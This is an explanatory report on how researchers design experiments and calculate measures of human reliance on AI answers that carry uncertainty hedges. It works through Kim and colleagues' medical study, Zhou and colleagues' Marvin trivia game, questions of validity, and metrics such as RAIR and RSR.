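# Measuring reliance and ecological validity in experiments on AI uncertainty communication

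## How an experiment on AI uncertainty works

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently even when their answers are false. One remedy researchers have proposed is the uncertainty expression, or hedge, which is a word, phrase or number such as "I'm not sure, but…" or "60% confident" that warns readers the answer may be wrong. Researchers who study hedges want to know whether people rely less on answers that carry them, and whether they do so in the right cases, because a hedge can also do harm by leading people to reject a correct answer.

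Researchers usually run experiments to study how people respond to AI uncertainty. They collect questions with known answers, obtain an AI system's answer to each, and prepare versions of those answers that differ only in how they express uncertainty. They then randomly assign participants to see different versions and record what each person decides.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports one such experiment. Microsoft, where four of the five authors worked, cites it in design guidance for product teams that recommends hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". Microsoft also warns that such measures can backfire and tells teams to test them on their own users.

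### One experiment from start to finish

The researchers invented a search engine, "AI system A", which answered questions in sentences and listed its sources. Its answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, which the researchers asked medical questions in July 2023, keeping the replies almost word for word. They chose eight yes/no questions that most lay people could not answer from memory, such as whether an adult who has never had chickenpox can get shingles (no) and whether spironolactone is an FDA-approved drug for acne (also no, though Copilot answered yes). The AI answered four questions correctly and four incorrectly. The researchers set this even split, so it does not show how accurate Copilot was in 2023 or how accurate current systems are.

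The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. The first group saw the AI's answers without hedges, such as one that began "Yes, Spironolactone is an FDA-approved drug". The second saw first-person hedges, and the hedged version of that answer began "I'm not sure, but it seems like". The third saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". In both hedged groups, only half the answers carried a hedge, and the computer picked that half separately for each participant. The fourth, the no-AI group, answered the same questions without seeing the AI's answers or being told about an AI system.

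In September 2023 the researchers recruited crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for small paid tasks. The final sample was 404 people in the United States. For each question, participants who had the AI rated their confidence in its answer, gave their own final "yes" or "no", rated their confidence in that answer, and ticked what they had based it on. They could open the AI's links or search the web, as they might at home. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire about the system, and the researchers told them that some of what they had read might be false.

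| Group | People | Agreement with the AI | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedge | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedge | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The agreement rate is the share of trials in which the participant's final answer matches the AI's. Both percentage columns hold estimates from a statistical model that allows for some people and some questions being harder to sway than others. Compared with no hedge, first-person hedges lowered agreement by about six percentage points and raised accuracy by about nine. Both differences were statistically significant, meaning that gaps this large would rarely appear by chance if the hedges had no effect. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but by smaller amounts that were not statistically significant.

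People in the no-AI group never saw the AI's answers, but their own answers still matched the AI's 58.4% of the time. A person who got all eight questions right would match the AI on exactly four, and people who make mistakes will sometimes make the same ones as the AI. The 58.4% is therefore the baseline for agreement without reliance, and the no-hedge group's 80.9% was significantly higher. The no-AI group was also significantly more accurate than the no-hedge group, so access to the answers of a system that was wrong half the time made people worse at the task. The first-person group was nearly as accurate as the no-AI group, but the researchers did not test that comparison because they wanted to limit the number of tests.

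Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have a stronger effect than impersonal ones, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. When they compared the two kinds of hedge directly, agreement and accuracy did not differ significantly. The only significant difference was in a questionnaire score for willingness to use the system. When they compared hedged with unhedged answers within each group, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect on agreement. Agreement fell significantly with the impersonal hedge, from 84.7% to 70.9%, while the fall from 79.5% to 73.4% with the first-person hedge was not significant. The results reasonably suggest that hedges reduce agreement, but which wording reduces it more is still open.

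### Reliance, trust and calibration

Reliance is the observable behaviour of using the AI's answer in one's own decision. Trust is an attitude towards the AI, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that drew on research into autopilots and industrial control systems, treats trust as part of a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. Trust does not always lead to reliance, since an operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also rely on a system to save time or effort, whatever they think of it.

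In the medical experiment, participants who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI significantly less than those who saw no hedges. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated six statements about the system's competence, honesty and good intentions, with averages of 3.86 out of 5 with hedges and 3.90 without. Willingness to use the system did fall, from 3.25 without hedges to 2.91 with them, so whether the questionnaire showed an effect depended on which part of trust it measured.

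Overreliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Research on automation calls these misuse and disuse, and Lee and See give examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. Appropriate reliance means relying on the AI when that helps and not when it harms.

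Two papers that both report "overreliance" may have counted different things. Kim and colleagues treat agreement with a wrong AI as a sign of overreliance, but a participant who answered "yes" to the spironolactone question may have believed it beforehand. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition, counting only people whose own first answer was right and who dropped it for the AI's wrong one. According to *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), mainly the more recent studies take the user's own decision into account in this way. Ibrahim and colleagues also include handing a task to a system when one should not, which leaves no single answer to mark right or wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found the definitions still fragmented.

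Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Of the answers that a well-calibrated system marks as 70% certain, about 70% are right. (Lee and See, among others, also use the word for the match between a person's trust and the machine's abilities.) A verbal hedge has no number to check, but hedged answers should at least be wrong more often than unhedged ones. In this experiment, hedges appeared on answers at random, so a hedged answer was, on average, as likely to be right as an unhedged one.

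The researchers deliberately made the hedges unrelated to whether the AI's answers were correct. This kept the results from depending on any one method of estimating an AI's uncertainty, and it gave them right and wrong answers both with and without hedges. It also affects how to interpret the accuracy gain, because a participant who rejected every hedged answer and accepted the rest would have scored 50% on average, no better than chance. People who did better must have used something besides the hedges, such as their own knowledge or a search. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet on 34.1% of the hedged questions and 23.0% of the unhedged ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that hedges can make people more careful around an unreliable system, but it doesn't test whether people can use hedges that do indicate which answers are more likely to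 be wrong.

### Four kinds of validity

Researchers group doubts about an experiment into several categories. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) argue that validity is a property of the conclusions people draw, not of the method itself, so a single experiment can support one conclusion well and another badly.

Dannels (2018) defines internal validity as the confidence that the supposed cause produced the observed effect. Random assignment provides it here, since the groups should otherwise have been alike. But the researchers discarded 252 of 656 completed responses after assignment, which would weaken the inference if the hedges influenced who failed the quality checks.

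Construct validity is the extent to which what researchers did and measured represents the concepts they want to discuss. The agreement rate is an imperfect measure of reliance, since the no-AI group had a rate of 58.4% without seeing the AI's answers. The hedges also replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" instead of being added to it. For example, one question asked whether deep vein thrombosis is a common side effect of Ocella, a contraceptive pill. The plain answer began with "Yes" and called it a serious side effect, but the hedged versions only called it a serious side effect, without addressing whether it is common. Agreement may have fallen partly because some readers could not tell what the AI's answer was.

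External validity is the extent to which a causal conclusion holds for other people, measures, settings and times. This experiment ran in English in 2023, with American participants and medical facts, and the paper warns that people in other cultures may react to uncertainty differently.

Ecological validity is how closely a study's tasks, materials and setting resemble the situations the researchers want to describe. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* documents psychologists applying the term to stimuli, tasks, settings, theories and data without always defining it. An acoustics paper, *Assessing the ecological validity of soundscape reproduction in different laboratory settings*, offers a more usable test, in which the participants, the conditions and the mental work of the task should each be representative of the real case. By that test, the medical experiment does well on materials,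 since the answers came from a working product and participants could search freely. It does worse on the task, because people looked up facts that somebody else had chosen, in one sitting, and could not ask the AI a follow-up question. Someone worried about their own symptoms might check far more, or might accept the first reassuring answer.

Improving one kind of validity often weakens another. Shadish and colleagues give the familiar example of randomization, which often helps internal validity but hampers external validity.

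### The choices behind the design

Anyone planning a similar study faces the same decisions as Kim and colleagues, starting with the trial format, which limits later choices. In their study, participants saw the AI's answer immediately and answered once, because the researchers did not expect lay people to know the facts unaided. In the two-answer format, participants answer, see the AI's answer, and then answer again. Without a first answer, researchers cannot see whether anyone changed their mind. This rules out several ways of calculating reliance, so Kim and colleagues had to compare agreement rates between groups instead.

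To judge whether participants relied on the AI appropriately, the researchers scored final answers against the truth. In an unplanned analysis, they also looked separately at the questions the AI got right and wrong, where hedges appeared to reduce overreliance without ending it. They recorded time, clicks on links, confidence and trust as well. In the raw data, participants clicked a link on roughly a third of the questions but said they had used their own reading of the linked sources on about two thirds.

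The choice of questions and AI answers strongly affected the results. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong, so doubt was often the right response, and doubting more looked wiser than it would with a system that is usually right. The researchers considered data quality a serious enough problem with the participants they chose that they wrote five exclusion rules before starting. They paid everyone who finished $5 for about 20 minutes' work, so a wrong answer about shingles had no consequences for a participant.

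The researchers pre-registered their hypotheses and statistical models, recording them before collecting any data. This stops people from picking the most flattering test afterwards, but the researchers still had to decide which groups to compare, and readers have to notice which comparisons they left out. Kim and colleagues used a fictional search engine and did not try to close the gap between it and a product that people use every day. They advise companies to test hedges on their own users before release, and they ask regulators to hold off on blanket requirements until there is more research.

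## Choosing what participants do in each trial

A trial is one question and everything the participant sees and does before the next one. Researchers who study hedges mostly use one of three formats: a single final answer with a no-AI group for comparison, the two-answer format, and a game in which participants choose between relying on the AI and looking the answer up later, instead of answering the question themselves.

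### One final answer and a no-AI group

Kim and colleagues asked participants for a single final answer in each trial of their medical experiment. Because they randomly assigned participants to groups, they could estimate the effects of the AI's hedges and of access to the AI without knowing what each person would have answered alone.

Both estimates are group averages, which can hide opposite effects. Suppose a hedge makes 15 people in 100 reject an answer they would otherwise have accepted, while nine others find the admission of doubt reassuring and accept an answer they would otherwise have rejected. Agreement then falls by six percentage points, as it would if the hedge had made six people reject the answer and nobody accept it.

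The no-AI group is also an odd baseline because its members do the task differently. In the medical experiment, they reported searching the internet on 92.9% of questions, against 19.1% for people who saw unhedged AI answers. So the gap in accuracy between those groups partly reflects searches that people with the AI didn't do. The comparison is a fair way to study what happens when written answers replace ordinary search results, but the no-AI group's answers are a poor estimate of what people with the AI believed before they read its answer. Researchers who want to estimate those earlier beliefs can forbid searching in every group, though this makes the experiment less realistic.

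This format suits studies of products that show an answer straight away, and questions that participants could not answer unaided. Its main drawback is that it needs more participants. In the medical study, more than a quarter of the sample was in the no-AI group and so never saw a hedge.

### Two answers, before and after the AI's

The two-answer format comes from psychological research on advice, which Bonaccio and Dalal reviewed in 2006. In these judge-advisor experiments, one person (the judge) makes a decision and another (the advisor) makes a recommendation. Typically the judge decides provisionally, receives the advice and then decides again. In the studies this report covers, the AI is the advisor.

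If researchers record each participant's answer before and after the advice, they can tell whether a change replaced a wrong answer with a right one or the reverse. They need to know this if they count overreliance only when people abandon a right answer of their own. Some people will also change their answers simply because they were asked twice. To estimate how often this happens, researchers can ask a separate group the same questions twice without showing any advice.

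In many trials, however, researchers can't measure switching because the participant's first answer already matches the AI's. If participants and the AI each answer 70% of yes/no questions correctly, independently of each other, they will initially agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of questions. Out of 20 questions, only about eight give the participant a chance to switch. Researchers can learn more from the other trials by asking participants how confident they are before and after seeing the AI's answer. They can also use questions with numerical answers, where participants can move part of the way towards the AI's answer.

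A more serious worry is that answering first commits people to their own view. Someone who has just written "no" may defend it to look consistent, or may have already found reasons for it. They have also thought about the question, unlike many people who ask a chatbot. Both effects would make people rely on the AI less than if they saw its answer first. However, people may take the second request for an answer as a hint that their first was wrong, which would make them rely on the AI more.

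People do seem to stick to their own judgement in some tasks. Campagner et al. (2026) report a substantial "self-anchoring bias" in AI-supported decisions about MRI scans, which undermined the help the AI could have given. The AI had the most influence on decisions about X-rays. But people can be attached to a judgement they never recorded, so this does not establish that recording a first answer causes the problem. Researchers can test that by randomly assigning some participants to see the AI's answer before giving their own on the same questions. If those participants agree with the AI more often, the difference estimates how much the two-answer format lowers reliance.

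The format works poorly when participants cannot answer alone. Most people don't know the capital of Palau, for example, so their first answer would be a blank or a guess. Replacing a guess with the AI's answer is sensible even if the AI turns out to be wrong. On a yes/no question, about half of all guesses will be right by luck, and a person who gives up a lucky guess for the AI's wrong answer would be recorded as abandoning a correct judgement, although they had only guessed. Nearly everyone may also switch to the AI's answer, which leaves little room for a hedge to make a difference.

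If people score close to chance in a pilot study without AI, the two-answer format is the wrong choice. It works best when participants know something about the task but make mistakes, and when researchers want to know who changed their mind and in which direction. For example, it suits people who review cases for a living and form a view before consulting a system, because it resembles their job.

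### Relying on the AI or looking the answer up

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had participants play a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. In each round, participants saw a question about a country's capital and Marvin's reply, then chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up later. The round ended with that choice, and participants never gave their own answer or looked one up. The researchers took the hardest capitals from the trivia site Sporcle so that hardly anyone would know the answers and participants would have to go by how Marvin worded its replies.

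In the control setting, players saw only the opening words of the reply, such as "I think it's…", and not the city. Twenty-five Prolific participants each judged 106 openings. The researchers took the wording from replies they had collected in 2023 from nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models. Players relied on Marvin 89.4% of the time when the opening was confident, 86.3% when it was a plain statement such as "The answer is…", and 9.5% when it was hedged.

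The result for plain statements matters for any study with a no-hedge group. Readers apparently treat an answer without a hedge almost as they would treat one that claims certainty, so such a group is not a neutral midpoint between doubt and confidence. Wording in between divided the players:

| Opening words | Players who relied on Marvin |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
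| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Each of these percentages comes from about 25 decisions, one per player, so the gap between "I think it's" and "I'm pretty sure it's" is two people. Another sample could easily change the order of neighbouring phrases, but it probably wouldn't swap the top and bottom of the table.

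The game is cheap and quick, and 25 people were enough to compare more than a hundred phrases. It works well for finding which phrases discourage people from relying on the AI, before testing a few of them in a larger experiment. Players never give an answer of their own, so the game cannot show whether the AI changed anyone's mind. For the same reason, accuracy here means relying on the AI's reply when it is correct and looking up the answer when it is not.

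### Telling participants how they did

Zhou and colleagues also ran three versions of the game that gave players feedback. Each had 25 new players and lasted 50 rounds. Marvin now gave its full answer, and players saw their updated score after every round. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking the answer up. The points had no effect on their pay. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so players would end with zero points if they always relied on Marvin or always looked the answer up.

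Under these rules, relying on an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average. This is above zero whenever *p* is above one half, so players should rely on any answer that is more likely right than wrong.

Outside the game, people can usually find the right answer by looking it up, which takes some time. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −1, and a search always succeeds but reduces the payoff by *c*. Relying on the AI is then better than searching only if 2*p* − 1 > 1 − *c*, or *p* > 1 − *c*/2. With a quick search (*c* = 0.2), the AI must be more than 90% likely to be right. The game's threshold of one half corresponds to *c* = 1, a search so tedious that it cancels the value of a right answer. People who play the game well are therefore practising a policy of relying on the AI more readily than they should when they can easily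 search.

In the calibrated setting, every confident reply was right and every hedged one was wrong. Players relied on 94% of confident replies and 7% of hedged ones in the early rounds, and on 99% and nearly 1% after about 20 rounds. Over the whole game, they made the right choice 97% of the time. This is good evidence that people can learn to use a perfect signal, but the signal from real models was much weaker. When Zhou and colleagues gave the 2023 models four-option multiple-choice questions, 53% of the confidently worded answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones.

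In the overconfident setting, Marvin gave five wrong answers in confident wording during the first 20 rounds, and the other 30 rounds were calibrated. In the underconfident setting, Marvin instead hedged five right answers during the first 20 rounds. Players in the overconfident setting made the right choice 76% of the time in the first phase and 86% in the second. Players in the underconfident setting went from 66% to 98%.

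Zhou and colleagues describe the overconfident group as overreliant because, in the early rounds, its players relied on 81% of confident replies when only 66% were correct. That comparison is misleading, because a player who cannot tell which confident replies are wrong does best by relying on all of them when well over half are correct. Always following the wording would have been right in 15 of the first 20 rounds, or 75%, in either setting. The overconfident group's 76% was therefore about as good as players could do from the wording alone, while the underconfident group fell short.

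The later rounds are more informative. Marvin's wording was perfectly reliable again in both settings, yet players who had seen confident errors still chose wrongly 14% of the time, against 2% for those who had seen needless hedges. This suggests that a few confident mistakes harm later choices more than a few unnecessary doubts do. The groups were small, and the researchers had removed the lowest-scoring 20% of players. They also report that the overconfident group relied on hedged replies more often than the control group, 9% of the time against 3%. However, they give the same control group figure as 9.5% elsewhere.

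The errors also always came early. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people form their impression of a language model early on, but testing this would require another group that saw the same errors late in the game.

Feedback after each trial is useful for studying how people learn how informative a system's hedges are. It is less suitable for predicting how people use a deployed assistant, because they may find out that an answer was wrong only days later, or never. Without feedback, participants interpret hedges as they would in ordinary conversation, which is probably closer to a person's first week with a chatbot. Feedback also makes each trial depend on the ones before it, so researchers who give it should decide in advance where the errors will fall, vary their position between participants, and analyze early and late trials separately. Showing the score only at the end of each block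 of questions is a reasonable compromise.

### Hiding the AI's answer

The control setting hid Marvin's answers to isolate the effect of wording. Players could not recognise a city, find it implausible or be impressed by a long explanation, so any difference in how they responded to the phrases had to come from the wording. This makes it a clean design for ranking hedges.

Giving participants only a few words to go on makes the wording matter more than it usually would. Hedged openings lowered reliance by about 80 percentage points in the game, whereas first-person hedges lowered agreement by about six points in the medical experiment. These numbers measure different behaviour, so they shouldn't be expected to match. Participants in the medical experiment had explanations and links to read, and they could search. Players of the game saw only a few words in each of 106 consecutive rounds,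 and most of them must have guessed that the study was about the wording. Many of the game's hedges were also doubled, as in "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

Players in the calibrated setting saw the full answer, and early on they relied on 94% of confident replies and 7% of hedged ones. Players who saw only the opening words relied on 89.4% and 9.5%. The comparison is rough, because the calibrated setting also had points and feedback, but it suggests that showing the name of a city nobody has heard of changes very little, and that wording has a large effect mainly because participants have no knowledge to weigh it against. Showing the answers would therefore not be enough to make the game realistic. Researchers would need to ask questions that participants know something about, or show them the kind of supporting text a real assistant provides.

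Hiding the answers also makes it doubtful that the choice counts as reliance, since players cannot use an answer they haven't seen. They are rating how much they would trust a reply that began this way, and a person who says they would look something up may not bother when a plausible answer is in front of them. Zhou and colleagues expect the harms in real use to differ from those in their experiments.

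### Comparing several agents

The same research group turned the game into a general method called Rel-A.I. (pronounced "rely"), which it recommends developers use before releasing a system. The published version, *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports nine user studies with 450 participants. It argues that people may rely on a model in ways its developers didn't intend even if the model's wording matches its accuracy perfectly, because reliance also depends on the setting of the conversation.

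Players in Rel-A.I. still see only the opening words and never the answer, but each person now plays with several agents in one sitting, and the agents differ in a single feature. People interpret phrases like "it's likely" very differently, and one person's baseline willingness to rely may be twice another's. Comparing each person's choices across agents removes most of that variation, so researchers need fewer participants. Afterwards, players rate how warm, competent and humanlike each agent seemed, and whether they would work with it again.

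In an earlier version of the paper, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment on greetings with 50 people. Two agents used the same mixture of confident, moderate and hedged wording, but one began half its replies with a phrase such as "I'm happy to help!". In the published abstract, they state that such greetings make people see a model as more competent and, in turn, rely on it 30% more.

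The earlier data do not support such a large effect. Greetings raised reliance by an average of 1.68%, and "I'm happy to help!" raised it by 2.87%. The 30% figure in that version is a difference between groups of players sorted by how much their view of the agent's competence had changed. Players who thought the greeting agent more competent relied on it more, but they rated its competence after playing, so relying on it may have raised their ratings. The 0.96 correlation between perceived competence and reliance also comes from group averages, which smooth out individual differences. In a separate analysis of the same data, perceived competence explained 33% of the variation in reliance. If the published studies used a similar comparison, their 30% is not the effect of adding a greeting either.

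In the experiment on prior interactions, fifty players met two agents that answered the same 30 geography questions. Both agents used moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's" on 20 questions. On the other ten, one agent used confident wording and the other used hedges. Players relied on the moderate phrases 52.4% of the time with the confident agent and 57.4% with the hedging one, though the paper's text gives 49% and 54%. The phrases were the same, so the agents' other replies must have changed how players interpreted them, with "I'm pretty sure" sounding doubtful next to "I'm certain".

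The reported test statistic for this difference (*t* = −62.25) overstates the evidence. The researchers used bootstrap resampling, which draws many new samples from the data already collected, and their test appears to treat 1,000 resampled averages per agent as 1,000 separate observations. If so, the difference is only about twice its standard error, at the edge of conventional significance. The effect is plausible, but someone should repeat the experiment with more people before relying on the size of the effect.

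When participants see both hedged and unhedged answers, they can use the contrast to decide which answers to doubt, and they may find an unhedged answer more credible simply because others are hedged. Participants who see no hedged answers don't get this contrast. Researchers should therefore match the share of hedged answers to the assistant they want to study, and report it. Having participants compare several agents in one session sharpens the contrast further, which makes it easier to detect that a feature matters but probably exaggerates how much it matters to someone who uses one assistant.

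### Giving advice automatically or on request

In all the designs above, the AI's reply appears whether or not the participant wants it. This keeps the experiment simple, because everyone sees the same hedges on the same questions. With most assistants, however, people first decide whether to ask, and hedges may affect that decision too. Someone who has read "I'm not sure" several times may stop asking, and an experiment that supplies the advice automatically would not detect this.

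Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary use by having people write their own queries for either a conventional search engine or one built on a language model. Those with the language model finished faster and wrote fewer but more complex queries. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the model was right, but they relied too much on its answers when it was wrong. In a second experiment, colour-coded highlighting helped people notice the errors and improved their accuracy without affecting other outcomes. So a warning about uncertainty can still work when participants write their own queries, although coloured text is a different signal from a verbal hedge.

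If participants write their own queries, two people with the same question may see different answers. A simpler compromise is a button that reveals a prepared answer. Researchers can then record whether people ask and whether they use the answer, but those who press the button will tend to be people who don't already know the answer. If earlier hedges discourage some people from asking, those who still ask in the hedged group will differ from those who ask in the unhedged group, and comparing them won't isolate the effect of the hedge. The main analysis should therefore include every trial for everyone assigned to a group, including trials where they didn't press the button.

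## Calculating how much people relied on the AI

At the end of an experiment, researchers have the AI's answers, the participants' final answers and, in the two-answer format, their first answers. The measures of reliance are different ways of counting these answers, and they can conflict even for the same participants. An invented example with small numbers makes this easy to check by hand.

### One hundred trials counted nine ways

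Suppose participants answer 100 yes/no questions in the two-answer format, and the AI is right on 60 of them. Their first answers differ from the AI's on 25 of the questions it gets right and 15 of the questions it gets wrong. Participants never change a first answer that matches the AI's. One group sees plain AI answers and another sees hedged versions, and both groups give the same first answers.

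| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 35 | 35 |
| Wrong | Right | Right (switched) | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (kept) | 5 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Right (kept) | 6 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (switched) | 9 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 25 | 25 |

Every measure for yes/no questions can be calculated from these six rows, except the second measure below, which also needs a no-AI group. We assume that this group's answers match the AI's 60% of the time, as the participants' first answers do. In the table, a "disagreement" is a trial in which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

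| Measure | Formula | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all trials | 89% | 78% |
| Agreement minus no-AI rate | Agreement rate − no-AI group's agreement rate | 29 points | 18 points |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ disagreements | 29/40 = 72.5% | 18/40 = 45% |
| Overreliance rate | Final answers that match wrong advice ÷ all wrong advice | 34/40 = 85% | 28/40 = 70% |
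| Underreliance rate | Final answers that reject right advice ÷ all right advice | 5/60 = 8.3% | 10/60 = 16.7% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to right advice ÷ disagreements with right advice | 20/25 = 80% | 15/25 = 60% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right first answers kept ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice | 6/15 = 40% | 12/15 = 80% |
| Accuracy on initial disagreements | Right final answers after a disagreement ÷ disagreements | 26/40 = 65% | 27/40 = 67.5% |
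| Accuracy | Right final answers ÷ all trials | 61% | 62% |

The hedge appears to have a large effect if a researcher reports only the switch fraction, and almost none if they report only accuracy. It looks very helpful by RSR and harmful by RAIR, even though all of these numbers are correct.

### Agreement and switching

Researchers can calculate the agreement rate without collecting a first answer, so they can use it in any format where participants answer the question. Subtracting the no-AI group's rate removes the matches that would have happened anyway, but the difference still depends on how often people would have disagreed with the AI without seeing its answers. Even if everyone copied every AI answer, the difference couldn't exceed 40 points in the example, or 10 points if the no-AI group had matched the AI 90% of the time.

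The switch fraction avoids this problem by counting only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* points out that an answer matching the AI's could come from the person's own judgement.

But because the switch fraction leaves out the matches, it misses any influence the AI has by agreeing with people. A person unsure of a wrong answer might have checked it if the AI hadn't confirmed it. In the example, the AI confirmed a wrong first answer 25 times, more often than it persuaded people to give up a right one.

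Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right. In the example, agreement fell by 11 points, but that figure doesn't show that participants missed five good corrections and avoided six bad ones.

### Three overreliance rates from one set of answers

Overreliance and underreliance rates do treat right and wrong advice separately. The versions in the table compare the final answer with the advice and don't use the first answer, so they also work in studies that collect only one answer. This means the overreliance rate includes the 25 trials in which participants were already wrong before they saw the AI's answer. In the example, a hedge can't make anyone abandon those answers, so the rate can't fall below 25/40, or 62.5%.

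Under the stricter definition, overreliance is the share of right first answers that people abandon after wrong advice. This share equals 100% minus RSR, and is 9/15 = 60% with plain answers and 3/15 = 20% with hedged ones.

Raees and Papangelis give a third formula in the appendix to their review. They also count only right answers that people abandoned, but divide by all disagreements, including those where the AI was right. That gives 9/40 = 22.5% and 3/40 = 7.5%. With this denominator, the rate tends to look low when the AI is usually right, because few disagreements then involve wrong advice.

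So the overreliance rate for plain answers is 85%, 60% or 22.5%, depending on which answers researchers count and what they divide by.

### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer and colleagues introduced RAIR and RSR in 2023. RAIR measures how often people drop a wrong answer for the AI's right one, and RSR measures how often they keep a right answer when the AI is wrong. Either number alone is misleading, because someone who always switches to the AI's answer has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, while someone who never switches has the reverse. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, therefore presents appropriate reliance as the pair of values.

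When the two measures move in opposite directions, people may simply have become more or less willing to follow the AI. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a case like this. Explanations that included examples raised RAIR by 0.3% to 32.9% compared with explanations based on features of the case, and lowered RSR by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. These ranges are confidence intervals, and they are wide enough that either effect could be trivial or large.

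When RAIR and RSR both fall, people have become worse at telling right advice from wrong. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 crowdworkers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. A time limit significantly lowered both measures among those who also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT.

A single score for appropriate reliance can hide this difference. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the AI's advice raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the researchers found no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

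**From RAIR and RSR to accuracy.** In the example, the number of right final answers is

35 + 25 × RAIR + 15 × RSR.

The 35 are trials in which the participant and the AI were both right from the start. With plain answers the sum is 35 + 20 + 6 = 61, and with hedged answers it is 35 + 15 + 12 = 62. RSR rose by twice as much as RAIR fell, but it applies to fewer trials, so the two changes nearly cancel out. If participants had disagreed with right advice 30 times and with wrong advice ten times, the same changes in RAIR and RSR would have lost six right answers and gained four. Papers that report RAIR and RSR should also report how many trials each is based on.

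Accuracy on initial disagreements combines the two in the same proportions. It is more sensitive than overall accuracy because it leaves out the 60 trials in which nothing could change, but it can't show which component changed.

RSR can have a very small denominator because it counts only trials in which the person's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, which may happen only once or twice per person. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gave 249 participants logic questions in batches of six, and the AI was wrong on two questions in each batch. A person's RSR for a batch could therefore only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and it was undefined if their first answers to both of those questions were wrong.

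Researchers can pool the trials of everyone in a group, but then people who disagree with the AI more often count for more. They can also calculate a value for each person and drop people for whom it can't be calculated, but this mostly removes people who did badly on their own. It is better to plan enough trials with wrong advice. A pilot study without AI shows how many right first answers to expect.

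### Where the definitions of RAIR and RSR differ

When the participant and the AI disagree on a yes/no question, one of them must be right. With more than two options, both can be wrong, and researchers have handled this case in different ways.

Following Schemmer and colleagues, He and colleagues leave these trials out. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) keep them in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They count it as good self-reliance when a participant keeps a wrong answer that differs from the AI's wrong answer, and as overreliance when the participant switches to the AI's. They argue that switching doesn't improve the answer, and that people may learn more by working through the question themselves. They call RAIR relative LLM reliance (RLR).

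The choice can change RSR a great deal. Suppose 100 of participants' initial answers differ from the AI's wrong advice, and 40 of those answers are right and 60 are wrong. Participants keep 24 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. RSR is then 24/40 = 60% by He and colleagues' definition and 42/100 = 42% by Bo and colleagues'. The second is lower because participants gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, which is not really a failing.

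Reliance is also hard to classify when someone drops a right answer for a wrong one that the AI never suggested. He and colleagues classify trials by whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were right. Under their scheme, this person counts as having relied on the AI, even though they rejected its answer. Researchers could avoid this by counting only switches to the AI's answer as reliance, but they would then need a separate category for people who switched to another answer.

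### Which measures researchers report

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, 13 an overreliance rate, ten RAIR and nine RSR. Eight reported the agreement rate, eight the switch fraction and eight the underreliance rate, while five reported accuracy on initial disagreements. In 20 of the experiments, participants gave a first answer, which RAIR and RSR require.

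These counts probably make RAIR and RSR look more established than they are, because the review excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching. The counts do show that researchers focus more on overreliance than on underreliance. This matters particularly for hedges, because any hedge that makes people reject more advice will look good in a study that reports only overreliance, whether or not the advice was right.

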